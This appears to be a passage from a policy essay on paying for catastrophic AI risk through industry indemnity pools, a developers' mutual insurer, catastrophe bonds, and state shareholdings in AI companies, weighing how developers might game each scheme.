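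Like the nuclear indemnity fee, the proposed formula measures a company's size better than how careful it is. A safety assessment would fix this if developers didn't control the assessor.

The main danger is that one accident could bankrupt several companies, the outcome the state most wants to avoid. The smallest competitor in the example might not have $6 billion, especially if investors had just lost faith in AI. Yearly instalments, which the nuclear scheme uses, would reduce this danger but make the public wait longer for its money.

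Normally, the developer responsible would have to spend all its own money before competitors paid anything. Friedman considers exceptions for a company whose survival would benefit everyone, perhaps because it is close to a safety breakthrough. Officials should be wary of this exception, because every failing developer would have a reason to claim it was close to one. Friedman also suggests making the competitors' help a loan, so that the failing company would at least have to repay it.

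### The mutual insurer

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier developers form a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. All three authors work at AIUC, which sells AI insurance.

Mutual insurers have a long history of preventing losses. Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire insurance mutual in Philadelphia in 1752. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, credit the mutual with encouraging brick construction and better firefighting equipment. A mutual's members pay for one another's losses, so they have a reason to object when one of them is careless. They also know more about their industry than an ordinary insurer does.

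Trout does not expect a mutual to form on its own. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends requiring the few most advanced developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for specific catastrophes. They could not use captives, because these would let the richest companies insure themselves and leave the others without partners for a mutual. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, but Trout expects ordinary insurers to stop offering cover well below $2 billion.

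If developers refused to form a mutual, the government could require insurance companies to create a joint pool to cover them. Trout expects the pool to cost developers more and prevent fewer accidents than a mutual would. The option would still help the government in negotiations, because developers could not block the scheme by refusing to organise.

A single mutual insuring the whole industry may have less interest in raising standards than its supporters hope. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. If every developer takes few precautions, a careless one may not be found negligent, and its insurer may owe nothing. The mutual could therefore save money by bringing its worst members up to the average while discouraging anyone from going much further. To address this, Trout proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it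 causes even if it was as careful as its competitors.

The mutual would also give developers a permanent forum for agreeing on a common position. It would have their money and risk data, and probably some protection from antitrust law. It could tell the government that no member would pay more than a certain premium for public cover. The industry would have better safety and a stronger negotiator, and the public might lose some of what it gained from fewer accidents by receiving lower premiums.

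Legislators could limit this in several ways.

| Rule for the mutual | What it prevents | How developers might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Public directors can veto changes to standards and premiums | Members agreeing to lower both | They press for directors who hope to work in the industry |
| The mutual has no role in negotiating public cover | One body refusing on behalf of everyone | A trade association lobbies instead |
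| Members report accidents directly to the government's pricing body | Members deciding together what officials learn | They record fewer incidents |
| Antitrust protection covers only safety work | A boycott organised through the mutual | They describe it as a safety measure |

The American nuclear industry already separates some of these jobs. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and leaves lobbying to the Nuclear Energy Institute. AI developers could still coordinate through their own trade body, but that body would not have the mutual's data or power over members' insurance.

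The public directors would need more than a vote each, because the developers could together outvote two officials on a board of nine. A veto would be better, along with the right to tell the government when they had used it.

### A price from investors

Catastrophe bonds would give the government a price for disaster risk set by investors rather than by developers or its own officials. In January 2026, Reti and Weil described in AI Frontiers how these bonds might work. A separate company would hold the investors' money in safe assets and return it if no specified disaster happened before the bond matured.

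Reti and Weil guess that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year and would want an extra four to six times that amount for taking such an uncertain risk. A developer would therefore pay 10 to 14 percent of the amount covered each year. If five developers each spent $10 million, the $50 million would buy roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is far less than the losses a backstop would have to cover, although Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

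Even a small market could show that a public premium was too low. Suppose investors charge 12 percent to bear a risk. If the amount they charge above the expected loss is six times that loss, the expected loss is about 1.7 percent. If it is only twice that loss, the expected loss is 4 percent. A government charging 0.5 percent for the same risk would be undercharging in either case.

But the two prices must be for the same risk. A bond that pays after $1 billion of damage is much more likely to be triggered than a backstop that starts at $20 billion, so the bond should cost more. The government could ensure this match by selling investors a small part of the backstop itself.

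The American flood insurance programme has sold some of its risk to bond investors since 2018. Its experience suggests that having outside investors price a risk doesn't force a government to charge enough for it. Congress cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt in 2017, and the law still limits most homeowners' premium increases to 18 percent a year, even when officials can see that the risk justifies more.

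Investors may know too little about AI disasters to price them, because they have no history of similar losses and can't see what developers know about their own systems. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, recommends an exercise the federal government has used for terrorism, in which it requires insurers to price hypothetical attacks. The same insurers could estimate the cost of specified AI disasters.

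The price of an AI bond would be most useful as a warning about the kinds of accident the bond names, rather than as a measure of all the danger from a developer. Trout's review of past catastrophes found that insurers price recognised but uncertain risks fairly well but do badly with risks nobody has considered. Business insurers, for example, had not expected the long shutdowns of the Covid-19 pandemic.

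Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds, the risk would seem to be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might also mean that investors disliked the contract. AI bonds would probably lose money when technology shares were falling, which makes them less attractive than hurricane bonds. Investors might also distrust the conditions for payment. Waiting for a court to decide who caused a disaster could take years, while a measurable trigger could fail to pay after a real catastrophe or pay out after a minor one. The World Bank's pandemic bonds, sold in 2017, paid about $196 million for Covid-19, but only in April 2020, after the disease had spread around the world.

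Developers could also try to influence the price. If the premium on $20 billion of public cover followed the bond market, lowering the market price by half a percentage point would save them $100 million a year. In a market of only $400 million, they might do that by getting friendly investors to buy the bonds. The pricing body should know who owns the bonds and treat the market price as one piece of evidence among several.

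### When the state owns shares

A government could also take shares as part of its payment for a backstop. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in growth from AI, partly by investing in AI companies. Anthropic had listed sovereign funds with stakes in AI among its policy ideas in October 2025. Neither proposal was about a backstop, but shares could easily become part of backstop negotiations.

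Equity stakes can earn the government large gains. In August 2025 the US government acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly money it had already promised the company in grants. It paid $20.47 a share, and by the end of October the price had roughly doubled, for a paper gain of more than $8 billion. A stake in a successful AI developer could similarly repay taxpayers for risks they had taken, but like the bank warrants of 2008, it would be worth most when nothing had gone wrong.

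Owning shares also gives the state a reason to prefer lenient terms, but with a small stake it still gains most of any increase in premiums. If the government owns 10 percent of a developer and raises the developer's premium by $1 billion a year, it collects the full $1 billion and loses about $100 million as a shareholder, for a net gain of about $900 million. With a 50 percent stake, it would gain only half of the increase.

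Safety conditions are a more serious problem because they bring in no money to offset the fall in the share price. If a six-month delay to a new model reduced the developer's value by $50 billion, a 10 percent stake would lose $5 billion. Officials would see that loss immediately but would not see any accident the delay prevented.

Japan has had this conflict since it took control of Tepco, the owner of the Fukushima plant. The government planned to pay for about 4 trillion yen of decontamination by selling its Tepco shares at a profit, and the company's profits depended heavily on restarting its largest remaining nuclear plant. Yet the nuclear regulator barred Tepco from running that plant from 2021 to 2023 because of security failures. An independent regulator can evidently impose strict terms on a company the state owns, at least for a while.

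An AI fund should therefore be separate from the body that sets backstop terms, and the ministers negotiating those terms should not be able to spend the fund's profits. Paying the profits directly to citizens might make the conflict worse, because millions of voters would then lose money when the government was strict with developers. Competition from a second supplier or a good open-weight model might be what the government needed to negotiate a better premium, but it would also reduce the value of the government's shares.
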